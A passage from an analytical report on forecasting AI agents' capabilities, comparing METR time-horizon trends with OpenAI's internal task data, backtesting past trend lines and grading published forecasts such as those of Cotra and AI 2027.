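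Part of the gap may come from counting different people's hours, since an expert could be up to ten times faster than METR's newcomers. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the code, this difference could explain up to a factor of ten. Removing the full factor would leave a gap of 3.3 times, or about seven months of progress. But OpenAI's published method refers only to the time "a human" would take, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the factor to apply.

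Real requests also fail for reasons that have little to do with the agent's ability. METR repairs broken test tasks, but in real work a researcher may ask for something ambiguous or impossible, or a tool may break halfway through. If the agent has to ask what the researcher meant, as a human colleague would, it may no longer count as having worked alone.

Failures of this kind affect ten-minute tasks as well as ten-hour ones, so they reduce horizons most at high success rates. If one request in five is impossible as written, no agent can reach 80% at any length, and the 80% horizon is zero however good the model is. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to 16 minutes to allow for unclear requests and tool errors, and argues that the uncertainty in this adjustment doesn't change the overall conclusions. That is probably right for a gap in level this large, but it is much less clear for the growth rate.

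### Whether the gap is growing

Naam writes that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. OpenAI's four published rates allow a rough check of this claim.

If the typical task length in each group is the geometric mean of its limits, it is 2.8 hours in the shorter group and 5.7 hours in the longer one, which is one doubling apart. In March, the log-odds of success were −1.21 and −1.90, so each doubling of human time lowered them by 0.69. Extending that line to shorter tasks gives even odds of success, the 50% horizon, at 51 minutes. In October, the log-odds were −0.16 and −0.62, a drop of 0.46 per doubling, and the 50% horizon was 2 hours 13 minutes. The horizon therefore doubled 1.4 times in seven months, or once every five months.

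On the same two lines, the 80% horizon is 13 minutes in March and 16 minutes in October, a pace at which it would double every 19 months. So the same four percentages can imply that agents are improving on real work nearly as fast as on METR's tasks, or much more slowly, depending on which horizon is used.

The two readings differ because the curve became flatter, as it did for Claude Opus 4.5 on METR's tasks. Success at OpenAI nearly tripled on the longer tasks but doubled on the shorter ones. The flatter slope cancels most of the improvement at the 80% level.

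The 80% figures also come from far outside the data, since a 16-minute task is about a tenth as long as the typical task in the shorter group. Small changes in the assumptions therefore matter a lot:

| Assumption | 50% horizon, March to October | Doubling time | 80% horizon, March to October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published rates as they stand | 51 min to 2 h 13 min | 5.0 months | 13 to 16 min | 19 months |
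| 10% of requests are impossible | 60 min to 3 h | 4.4 months | 15 to 26 min | 9 months |
| October rate for 4–8 hours is 32%, not 35% | 51 min to 2 h 21 min | 4.7 months | 13 to 28 min | 6 months |
| Same slope in both months (average of the two) | 37 min to 2 h 30 min | 3.5 months | 7 to 28 min | 3.5 months |

An error of three percentage points is possible. A measured rate of 35% would have a 95% margin of error of about 13 points either way with 50 sessions, the minimum for OpenAI's September graph. OpenAI's October sample may be much larger, but the classifier's mistakes and the guesses about human time add errors that a larger sample wouldn't remove.

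OpenAI sorts tasks into more than two length groups, and a curve fitted to all of them would be better than this two-group line. The line gives 16 minutes without any adjustment. Naam's 16 minutes includes an upward adjustment, so the unadjusted figure must be lower. This suggests that agents fail on short tasks more often than the line predicts, as they would if they couldn't complete some requests of any length.

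OpenAI's version of the capabilities index is a fairer comparison than METR's chart because it covers the company's own models. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI*, the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. At the usual five points per doubling, that is a doubling every 111 days, or 1.9 doublings between March and October. The task data show 1.4 doublings at 50% success and 0.4 at 80%. On these figures, the gap widened by about 40% at 50% success and almost tripled at 80%.

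So Naam is probably right that the gap has been growing, but the evidence for fast growth comes from the 80% reading, which is the less reliable of the two. Changes in the mix of tasks may also hide some of the progress. OpenAI warns that researchers may hand over different work as the models improve, and in September it described them delegating more high-level and long tasks. Sorting the tasks by length doesn't fully correct for this, because a four-hour job that a researcher gives an agent in October may be messier than any four-hour job they would have delegated in March.

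METR found that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, which Zvi thinks has been obvious for some time. But the published evidence is benchmark scores, which could accelerate while success on researchers' actual requests rose at a steadier pace.

Whether to use the 50% or the 80% reading depends on what happens to the agent's work. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a chart based on 50% success doesn't address reliability at all. An agent that succeeds half the time can still save a lot of work if a programmer reviews every result and throws away the failures, but even 80% is far too low if the output goes straight to customers. Forecasters can't use any of these doubling times with much confidence in the second case.

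### Work that passes the tests but falls short

Benchmark success can overstate real success even on well-specified coding tasks. METR's *Notes* describe a March 2026 study in which project maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a program, judged code changes that recent agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes, although all of them had passed the benchmark's automatic tests.

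If the maintainers rejected half of the passing changes at every task length, an agent that passed the tests 80% of the time would produce acceptable work 40% of the time. An agent that always passed would reach only 50%. Dividing the horizon by a fixed number can't represent this, because maintainers would still reject half of the passing changes on the shortest tasks. METR cautions that the result is for agents that had no further tuning or human feedback. Programmers routinely revise their code after a review, and an agent with the maintainer's comments could probably make some of the rejected changes acceptable.

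A forecaster who starts from OpenAI's data shouldn't halve the success rate again. OpenAI's classifier is applied to the outcomes of real sessions, so it should already count some of this unusable work as failure. It may miss some, since TechRadar reports that apparently finished tasks can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct.

Results on judgement tasks are harder to convert into a forecast date. The models in METR's November update designed no useful evaluations and scored philosophical arguments worse than people did. Newsroom America reports that METR considers newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Both findings can be true if an evaluation can meet the bar without being useful. Such ratings show the direction of change but are not measured in units of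 time, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on these tasks to remain difficult to establish.

AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which agents showed poor judgement over multi-day research projects. Researchers with two unpublished papers wrote down the main questions behind them, and agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer them. The researchers rejected both of the resulting papers. The agents had proposed some impressive directions but dropped their most ambitious ones within the first day. When their own automated reviews found problems, they added caveats to the findings instead of changing course. Both runs ended with more than half of the budget for model use unspent.

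Two projects are too few to estimate a success rate, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Still, these failures matter for long software projects, where a programmer sometimes has to abandon a design that isn't working, a skill that shorter tasks rarely test.

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains METR's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement for the same money. The agent is cheaper below that budget, and the person is cheaper above it.

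The test was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that people need about 16 hours for each 1% gain in speed, or around $2,500 of labor at $150 an hour. Six AI models then tried to beat the March 2026 record, each with up to $10,000 per run. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of two older models were noise.

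At $150 an hour, $3,300 would pay for 22 hours of human work. METR considers its estimate of the human cost very uncertain, and stronger models have come out since. But the result suggests that an agent can be good value for a day's worth of improvement but poor value for a month's worth, so a forecast that limits cost should give a later date than one that doesn't.

### Moving the crossing date

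To turn a benchmark forecast into one for real work, the forecaster needs the size of the gap today and the pace at which horizons on real work are growing. The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose the success rate, whose hours count and whether people may help, and use the same rules for the benchmark and the workplace.
2. Divide the benchmark horizon, H, by the workplace horizon at the same date. The result is the level gap, G.
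3. Estimate the doubling time on real work, D, separately from the benchmark's.
4. Calculate the wait from that date:

wait = D × log₂(target × G ÷ H)

This forecast for a work-week at 50% success starts from mid-October 2026. The best models reportedly already reach that target on METR's new suite, with a horizon of about 40 hours. The rough fit to OpenAI's data gives 2.2 hours for real work, so G is 18, or 4.2 doublings. (This is smaller than Naam's 33 because it compares 50% horizons.) If real work improved as fast as the benchmark, doubling every 110 days, agents would need another 459 days and reach the target in January 2028. The lower starting level therefore accounts for 15 months of delay. With the five-month (153-day) doubling time from OpenAI's data, they would need 638 days, so the slower growth adds another six months and moves the date to July 2028.

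The next table repeats the calculation for 80% success, starting from 16 minutes. Reaching a work-week from there takes 7.2 doublings.

| Doubling time on real work | Work-week at 50% success | Work-week at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 110 days | January 2028 | December 2028 |
| 131 days | April 2028 | May 2029 |
| 153 days | July 2028 | October 2029 |
| 19 months | – | 2038 |

The last row uses the slow doubling time estimated for the 80% horizon. It deserves little weight, because changing one success rate by three percentage points cuts that doubling time to six months. But it can't be ruled out, so the range for the 80% date should have a much longer late tail than the range for METR's published horizon.

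The replies to Naam change the starting point. If 10% of requests are impossible, the 50% horizon on the remaining tasks is already three hours and doubles every 4.4 months, which moves the date from July 2028 to February 2028. Whose hours are counted matters more. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own experts and a newcomer would take three times as long, a work-week of a newcomer's time is only 13 expert hours, and the date moves from July 2028 to November 2027. At the full factor of ten, it moves to February 2027. For a week of the existing team's time, the July 2028 date still applies.

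All these dates assume OpenAI's current mix of tasks. The success rate is 79% on monitoring but 25% on code for running models. If the tasks are equally long, that difference corresponds to about five doublings of task length at October's slope, which is as large as Naam's gap. A company whose projects resemble code for running models should start from a horizon shorter than 2.2 hours, and one that lets an engineer divide up the work and supervise it, as Sumner did with Bun, can expect useful results much sooner.

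The calculation also gives a fairly clear answer to one question from the start of the report. OpenAI's figures will very probably not show agents completing 80% of tasks of 16 to 40 hours by 30 June 2027. A typical task in that range takes 25 hours. To grow from 16 minutes to 25 hours by that date, the 80% horizon would have to double every 39 days, more than twice as fast as METR's quickest estimate for its test tasks. METR's published 50% horizon may well pass 40 hours by the same date.

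## How past trend lines compared with later measurements

Several published trend lines are now old enough to backtest. A backtest applies the forecasting method to data up to a past date and compares the predictions with later measurements.

### METR's line of March 2025

In its first paper, METR found that time horizons had doubled every 212 days since 2019, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249 days. The newest model in the data was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released on 24 February 2025, which has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes on TH1.1. Claude Opus 4.6 came out 346 days later. At METR's rate, the best horizon would have doubled 1.63 times by then, to 3.1 hours, but METR measured about 12 hours.

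The trend line was too low by a factor of 3.9, or almost two doublings. It would have reached the measured 12 hours in late March 2027, nearly 14 months after Claude Opus 4.6 came out. Using the ends of METR's interval for the growth rate, instead of the central rate, gives predictions of 2.6 to 4.1 hours, which are still below the 5-hour lower end of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6. Estimates corrected for noise in the human times are about 7 hours, more than double the central prediction.

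A consistent error in the human times wouldn't explain the miss, because it would shift both models' horizons by the same factor.

In the same paper, METR also calculated a faster rate using only models released in 2024. That rate, a doubling every 104 days, predicts a 10-hour horizon for February 2026. The table compares both rates with later measurements, giving each horizon as a multiple of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's on the same suite.

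| Model | Predicted at 212 days | Predicted at 104 days | Measured on TH1 | Measured on TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (April 2025) | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 1.7 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | 2.4 | 6.0 | 3.1 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 2.4 | 6.2 | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 3.1 | 10 | – | 12 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 3.8 | 15 | – | 16 or more |

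Every measurement is above the slow prediction. The fast prediction is within about half a doubling of every TH1.1 result, sometimes too low and sometimes too high.

The choice of suite matters most for the models from the middle of 2025. The forecast was about TH1, so TH1 results are the fairer test, but they stop in November 2025. On TH1, the slow rate still matched the results better than the fast one on 19 November, when GPT-5.1-Codex-Max came out. With the result for Claude Opus 4.5, released five days later, the fast rate matched better. In January 2026, METR still described its measurements over 2025 as "consistent with historical trends", which was a fair reading of most of the TH1 results. The TH1.1 figure for GPT-5 favours the fast rate, but METR didn't publish it in 2025.

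### Which rate a careful reader could have chosen

In March 2025, the fast rate was hard to trust, partly because METR had data on only six models from 2024 and 2025. In earlier exploratory work without the very short tasks, METR had found a doubling time of about three months using only models from 2024, and judged that extrapolating from them would not be robust. It wrote the 66 short tasks to extend the trend back to GPT-2 and reduce this problem.

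Some evidence also suggested that the trend was speeding up. The time horizons of o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were above the long-run trend line, even when METR changed the scoring method, although METR found the gap hard to distinguish from noise. On SWE-bench Verified, horizons doubled even faster, about every 70 days, but the time estimates for its tasks were questionable. METR also thought that training models to act as agents was more likely than not to speed up the trend.

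A careful forecaster would probably have used both rates. Weighting them equally gives a central estimate of about 5.6 hours for February 2026, with scenarios of 3 and 10 hours. The measured 12 hours is still 1.1 doublings above the central estimate, but it would have fallen inside the forecaster's range with some allowance for measurement error.

METR found that growth since 2023 nearly matched the rate for the whole six-year period. This showed that the past trend was fairly straight, but it didn't rule out a later speedup.

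Long-run fits are also slow to reflect a change of pace. By January 2026, after another year of new models, METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2019 had fallen only from 212 days to 196. The new estimate was well inside the original interval, even though the trend line had already underestimated Claude Opus 4.5 by a factor of two. An accurate interval for the average pace since 2019 can still be a poor guide to the next twelve months. METR noticed that the fit looked slightly less linear with the new suite's results.

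### The dates for month-long tasks

In its first paper, METR estimated that AI agents would reach a work-month horizon in late 2029, with an 80% interval from late 2028 to early 2031. Assuming progress followed the 2024–2025 trend instead, METR placed half of the probability in 2027 and early 2028.

No published horizon has reached a work-month yet, so neither forecast has resolved. But press reports put the best models at about a work-week by September 2026, which is 2.06 doublings short of a work-month. If models don't reach a work-month until October 2028, each remaining doubling will have taken about a year, much slower than any pace METR has measured. They will therefore probably reach it before the 80% interval begins. The July 2027 median from the example forecast fits the faster scenario.

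METR's interval covered uncertainty from the choice of tasks and models, variation between runs, noise in the human times and some choices in the fitting. It left out future changes in the trend and differences between the test tasks and real work, which METR said accounted for most of its uncertainty. Quoting the interval as METR's full forecast therefore overstated METR's confidence.

The paper also showed how sensitive the date was to the doubling time. Starting from o1's horizon of 39 minutes and a doubling time of 218 days, a horizon of one work-month was eight doublings, or 4.8 years, away. Halving o1's horizon would delay the date by 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time would delay it by 4.8 years. Halving the doubling time would move the date up to spring 2027, close to current forecasts. METR had identified the doubling time as the most important source of error, but its interval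 gave very little weight to a doubling time that short.

METR expected AI to automate a substantial part of AI research once time horizons reached tens of hours, which would shorten the remaining doublings. This judgement has held up better than its trend line. METR's 2026 study of Anthropic supports the expectation about automation, but public time-horizon data don't yet show shorter doubling times.

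Old forecasts are easy to misremember once new data come in. In November 2026, Newsroom America, relaying MIT Technology Review, reported that METR's original plot had shown a doubling every four months, when the original figure was seven months. Readers relying on the report would conclude that the original trend line had been about right.

### A line fitted in October 2026

Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) extend METR's trend in *The Customer Is the Builder*, a study of whether companies will start building software they now buy. They fit straight lines to the record-setting models on TH1.1. For models since 2023, the doubling time is 129 days (95% interval 102 to 154), which is about sevenfold growth a year. They also fit a line to all models since 2019, which rises more slowly.

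| Target | Success rate | Line since 2023 | Line since 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work-week | 50% | December 2026 | November 2027 |
| Work-month | 50% | September 2027 (April 2027 to February 2028) | November 2028 |
| Work-month | 80% | September 2028 | August 2030 |
| Work-year | 80% | January 2030 | August 2032 |

The faster line, which doubles every 129 days, reaches a 50% horizon of one work-day in February 2026 and one work-year in about December 2028. The work-day date matches the release of Claude Opus 4.6, but the line was partly based on that model, so the match isn't independent evidence that the forecast was right. The slower line's two 50% dates imply a doubling time of about 178 days, so it doesn't reach one work-day until autumn 2026, about eight months after Claude Opus 4.6 passed that mark.

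AI agents may already have reached the work-week mark, sooner than the faster trend line predicts. The press reports about TH2 concern models released by September 2026, three months before the date predicted by that line. This is only a rough check because it compares results from two different suites.

The range in brackets runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of a bootstrap that resamples only the models, so it shows how much the date depends on which models are in the data. It leaves out the uncertainty from METR's choice of tasks, as Malo and colleagues acknowledge, and it doesn't allow for errors in the human times or a future change of pace. The range spans ten months, and the slower line's date falls nine months after it ends.

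The rule for including models may also make the trend line slightly too flat. Malo and colleagues followed METR's practice of leaving out models with horizons above 16 hours. This excluded a model released in April 2026, evidently Claude Mythos Preview, with an estimated horizon of 17.4 hours. The trend line was at about 10 hours for that date, so including the model would have made it steeper. Estimates that high are unreliable, but removing only the highest results lowers the slope.

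In a backtest, Malo and colleagues fitted a trend line to the horizons of record-setting models released in 2023 and 2024, then compared it with the eight record-setting models that came later. All eight had longer horizons than the line predicted, and the median was 3.6 times as long. That gap is 1.8 doublings, or about eight months of progress at the pace they currently estimate.

This seems to conflict with the success of METR's 104-day rate, which also came from data up to 2024. One difference is that the backtest's window includes the flat stretch of 2023. Another is that the backtest stays on the fitted line, while the earlier comparison starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was already above the long-run trend. Extrapolation can therefore look much more accurate in one backtest than in another that uses nearly the same data.

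A forecaster at the end of 2024 couldn't have drawn the trend line in this backtest, because METR published its method in March 2025 and the TH1.1 results in January 2026. The backtest is still a reasonable check of whether the trend stayed straight, but it doesn't show how accurate a forecast made in 2024 would have been.

Malo and colleagues also warn against treating their dates as dates for finished products. They describe the Craft suite, an open-source attempt to recreate programs such as Photoshop and Excel. Its contributors and their agents produced 12 applications and 2.6 million lines of code in 12 days, but the median application is 50% ready for real work, according to the project's own roadmaps.

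### Forecasting benchmark scores through a rating

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tried to predict benchmark scores instead of time horizons. A score can't rise above 100%, so a straight line eventually gives impossible answers. Their method has two steps:

1. Fit a straight line to the ratings of record-setting models by release date. The ratings come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. They use the Elo system, best known from chess, and have no upper limit.
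2. Convert the rating into a benchmark score with the same kind of S-shaped curve that Epoch AI uses for its index.

The rating step helps because many models have a rating but few have a score on any particular agent benchmark. Pimpale and colleagues compared this method with five others, some of which started from the computing power used in training or replaced the rating with a combined score from several benchmarks. They sorted 38 models by release date into four groups and tested each method on every group after the first, fitting it each time to all the earlier groups. The table gives the typical error for record-setting models, in percentage points.

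| Intermediate measure | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Chatbot Arena rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Combined benchmark score | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Forecasting from release date through the combined score worked best. Pimpale and colleagues instead chose the rating, which came second, because almost every leading model had one.

This backtest provides little evidence about the accuracy of forecasts a year ahead. Some of its test periods were only two months long, as the paper notes, and its benchmarks tested knowledge, reasoning and following instructions. The paper then used the method to forecast agents' performance on three much more practical tests almost a year ahead.

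| Benchmark | January 2026, simple scaffold | January 2026, best scaffold | Date for a high score, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 54% | 87% | 90% in March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench (hacking) | 55% | 66% | 90% in December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.73 | – | 1.0 in December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) |

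The first two dates assume the best scaffolds. A score of 1 on RE-Bench is the expert level, and the interval for the date when agents reach it spans almost eight years.

The 87% forecast for SWE-bench Verified was fairly close. Anthropic reported about 81% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, one of the best results published before the forecast's date. The forecast was therefore about six points too high, less than the typical error in the backtest. Pimpale and colleagues had expected it to be too low, because they made no allowance for models that use more computing power to reason before answering.

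The forecast implied that the best agent would fail 13% of the problems. Claude Opus 4.5 failed 19%, which is six percentage points higher but almost 50% more failures than forecast.

The 54% forecast is harder to check because it was for one fixed scaffold with three tools, at most 50 messages per problem and no extra attempts. When Pimpale and colleagues wrote their paper, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with that scaffold and 62% with the best public one. A later model scored 81%, which suggests that 54% was too low, but confirming this would require a run under the original limits.

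The RE-Bench forecast was probably too late. METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 did very well on RE-Bench problems in February 2026, ten months before the forecast's central date for expert-level performance. METR counted a run as a success if it matched the average result of people who worked for seven to nine hours, which is not quite the same as a score of 1. The result is consistent with the forecast's very wide interval.

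### When the target itself is faulty

SWE-bench Verified turned out to be a poor target for a forecast. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems (27.6% of the benchmark) that models often failed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. Epoch AI has since rated the benchmark flawed.

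The audit's figures imply that at least 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, are faulty. An agent that fixed every bug correctly could therefore score as low as 84%, below both the 87% forecast and the 90% threshold. Some correct solutions would pass the faulty tests by luck, so 84% isn't a strict upper limit. A model might also pass by reproducing the original fix from its training data, so a score of 90% wouldn't show that it could repair 90% of such bugs.

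Tests can also be too lenient. Project maintainers would have rejected about half of the passing changes that METR showed them. This doesn't cancel out the effect of faulty tests that reject correct work, because those tests loosely limit how high scores can go, while lenient tests inflate the scores below that limit. The S-shaped curve can therefore fit the scores well and still reflect the benchmark's faults as much as the models' ability.

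A forecast of a benchmark score can be checked against the published score even if the benchmark is a poor measure of real ability. Before using that comparison to judge a method for forecasting real ability, forecasters need to check whether the benchmark measures it. A forecast that narrowly missed the SWE-bench Verified score is weak evidence that using a rating to make forecasts works better than extending a time-horizon trend.

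### How much these comparisons prove

Most extrapolations of METR's time horizons made before the new models of 2025 came out were too slow, by up to about two doublings within a year or so. The UK AI Security Institute's trend for hacking tasks was also too slow. The forecast for the best SWE-bench Verified scaffold was slightly too high, and Naam finds that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overestimate what agents can do on real work inside OpenAI.

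In 2025, METR looked for signs of this gap between tests and real work. It rated its longer tasks on 16 features that make work messy, such as unclear goals or limited resources. On tasks under an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points in both the messier half and the tidier half. But the average task had only 3.2 of the 16 features and none had more than 8, while METR thought that writing a good research paper would have 9 to 15. The result therefore doesn't rule out slower progress on very messy tasks.

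Forecast errors for METR's time horizons are also less independent than they look. If eight models each had an independent, even chance of being above the trend line, all eight would be above it once in 256 times. But METR tests the models on the same tasks, and their developers use similar methods. In METR's first paper, the correlation between models' results was about 0.73, or 0.40 after allowing for task length. If forecast errors had a correlation of 0.40, the average of eight would be about as informative as the average of two independent errors. Two independent errors would both be above the line a quarter of the time.

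The backtests of METR's line and of the 2023–2024 line mostly measure the same faster growth since 2024, so they can't show whether trend lines usually predict growth that is too slow. METR's first forecast is less than two years old, so there has been time for only one complete, non-overlapping test of a year-long forecast. An 80% interval should miss one outcome in five, but a miss by a factor of four suggests that the interval left out something important.

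The old trend lines gave dates that were too late, but recent fits already include the fast growth those lines missed, so moving every date earlier would count that growth twice. The old errors are more useful for setting the width of the range. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6, the best horizon doubled about every 97 days, 2.2 times as fast as METR's line. If today's 110-day estimate were wrong by the same factor in either direction, the doubling time would be 50 or 242 days. The best horizon would then grow from a work-week in September 2026 to a work-month in December 2026 or January 2028. The example forecast's range for METR's published figure runs from February 2027 (10th percentile) to December 2027 (80th percentile), which is slightly too narrow to include either date.

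## How forecasters' own predictions have fared

Most published forecasts combine a trend with the forecaster's judgement. For example, a forecaster who suspects that the latest record was lucky, or that a benchmark is about to become too easy, may move the predicted date. Enough of these forecasts have now resolved or nearly resolved to check whether judgement made them more accurate.

### Forecasts from 2021

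In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, published forecasts he had commissioned through the prediction platform Hypermind. The forecasters predicted the best scores on four benchmarks by 30 June in each year from 2022 to 2025. The table shows how the forecasts for 2022 turned out.

| Benchmark | Central forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition maths) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
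| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something-Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial (recognising deliberately altered images) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH result was far above anything the forecasters had considered likely. They had not expected a score of about 50% until 2025, and Steinhardt had expected even slower progress. The result came from a single model, Minerva, which Google announced in the last days before the deadline. If Google had released it slightly later, the forecast would have looked much better.

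Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* scenario, wrote a five-year forecast, "What 2026 Looks Like", the same summer. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* judges it remarkably accurate and lists a few errors. Kokotajlo expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He also expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda that didn't happen. He attached no probabilities to these predictions, so we can't tell from them whether he was overconfident.

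### Too much progress expected for 2025

Forecasts of benchmark scores for 2025 were mostly too high. Respondents to a survey by the forecasting organisation Sage predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would reach 88% by the end of the year, but it reached 81%.

Ajeya Cotra answered the survey on 13 December 2024 and overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark. The exception was FrontierMath, where OpenAI's o3 raised the best score from about 2% to 24% a week after she answered. She underestimated the leading AI companies' combined annualised revenue, predicting about $17 billion for December 2025 when it reached about $30.5 billion. The survey's starting figure of $4.5 billion may have been too low, since a friend of hers found about $6.4 billion. The same growth from the higher figure would have given $24 billion, so the low baseline may explain about half of her error.

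Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* argues that the overshoot gives forecasters as a group little reason to change their views. It also found that people who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later. This correlation wasn't guaranteed, because someone who thinks benchmarks are weak evidence of ability at real work could expect rapid benchmark progress and still expect high-level machine intelligence to arrive late.

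Some individual predictions were much further off. According to *2025 in AI predictions*, Elon Musk thought that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that, in the same year, one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a handful of famous open questions in mathematics. Victor Taelin was willing to bet up to $100,000 that by the end of the year his company would have artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as well as he could. The review grades Musk's prediction mostly false and the other two false.

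Anthropic forecast that "powerful AI," roughly a system that matches Nobel Prize winners in most fields, would arrive by late 2026 or early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Ryan Greenblatt puts the chance of this at about 6%, but credits the company for making a prediction at all. The forecast's deadline is still a few months away.

### Three forecasts for the end of 2026

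In late 2025, METR staff answered an informal poll about how long the best 50% horizon would be at the end of 2026, if METR still reported something like it. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max then held the record, at under three hours. The 12 people who answered one question on average gave a 68% chance that the horizon would pass 16 hours, and the 10 who answered another gave a 29% chance that it would pass 32 hours. About half the respondents were technical researchers. One reader thought these forecasts were far above the trend.

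On 8 May 2026, METR published an estimate of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, so the first threshold was passed almost eight months before its deadline. The second has probably been passed too, if the press reports that the best models finish work-week tasks on TH2 describe METR's central estimate.

On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast that the longest 50% horizon METR reported by 31 December would be 24 hours, with a 60% range from 15 to 40. She noted that METR probably wouldn't be able to measure a horizon as long as 40 hours accurately.

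She abandoned the forecast within about seven weeks. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached a time horizon of 12 hours in February, and she no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half the time on 24-hour tasks after ten more months at that pace. Her new guess was a time horizon of more than 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it.

The outcome may well fall between her two forecasts. If the best horizon was 40 hours in early September and doubles every 110 days, it will be about 85 hours on 31 December. That is more than twice the top of her January range and somewhat below her revised figure. METR might not publish a result for a December model by then, in which case the official number could stay near 40.

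The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, the public, and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) a similar question about the 80% horizon at the end of 2026. The three groups' median forecasts were between 3 and 3.5 hours. On 8 May, Claude Mythos Preview nearly matched them with a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. If the horizon doubled every 110 days from that model's April release, it would reach about 17 hours by the end of the year.

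These forecasts are easier to compare as doubling times, each measured from the model that held the record at the start.

| Forecast for the end of 2026 | Central figure | Starting point | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's staff | about 22 hours at 50% (interpolated) | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 4.5 months |
| Cotra, January | 24 hours at 50% | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.7 months |
| Forecasting Research Institute's panels | 3–3.5 hours at 80% | Claude Opus 4.5 | about 6 months |
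| Reported for TH2 | – | – | 3.6 months |

Cotra's median was only slightly more hours than that of METR's staff, but the staff's forecast was bolder because they made it before METR published its result for Claude Opus 4.5. That model raised the record from under three hours to almost five. Cotra seems to have expected slower growth to soon cancel out most of that jump.

Her other January forecasts suggest that she could have predicted a longer time horizon. Her median forecast was that the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index would rise from 154 to 169 during the year, in line with the existing trend. The time horizon usually doubles with every five points, so a 15-point rise implies three doublings, from Claude Opus 4.5's 4 hours 49 minutes to about 39 hours. That is close to the top of the range she gave for the time horizon. Her index forecast still looks good, since Epoch AI's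 trend reaches 170 on 1 January.

### The grades for AI 2027

*AI 2027* included numerical forecasts as well as a story, so its authors could check it. In its scenario, coding agents behave more like employees during 2025, taking instructions through workplace chat and sometimes saving a programmer hours or days. They are impressive in selected examples but unreliable in practice. A superhuman coder, an AI better than the best human programmers, arrives in March 2027, earlier than some of the authors expected. Eli Lifland's median was 2030, although the timelines model he had helped build gave December 2028.

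In early 2026, the AI Futures Project assessed its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each measurable prediction, it estimated the pace of actual progress relative to the scenario, with 1 meaning exactly on pace, then averaged the results within and across categories. Progress was at 58% to 66% of the predicted pace, depending on the kind of average, which the group summarised as about 65%.

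| Measure | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| 80% horizon, compared with the chart as first published | pace of 1 | 0.66 |
| 80% horizon, compared with the authors' model | pace of 1 | 1.04 |

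The last two rows differ because the original chart mistakenly showed horizons growing too fast. The lower grade is the fair one for the forecast readers saw in April 2025, but the higher one is more useful for deciding whether to trust the model behind it.

The overall score also depends on which average is used. Counting all 15 predictions equally gives a mean of 75%, but seven of them concerned computing power, and the authors didn't want those to dominate. The lowest score, 17%, was for how much AI speeds up research on AI software. One of the authors explained in a discussion at Second Thoughts that this score was low mostly because they had changed their minds about the starting level. When they wrote the scenario, METR hadn't yet published its randomised trial in which experienced programmers took longer with early-2025 AI tools than without them. The AI Futures Project has since said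 that its estimate of the speedup for late 2025 was about what it had originally assumed for early 2025.

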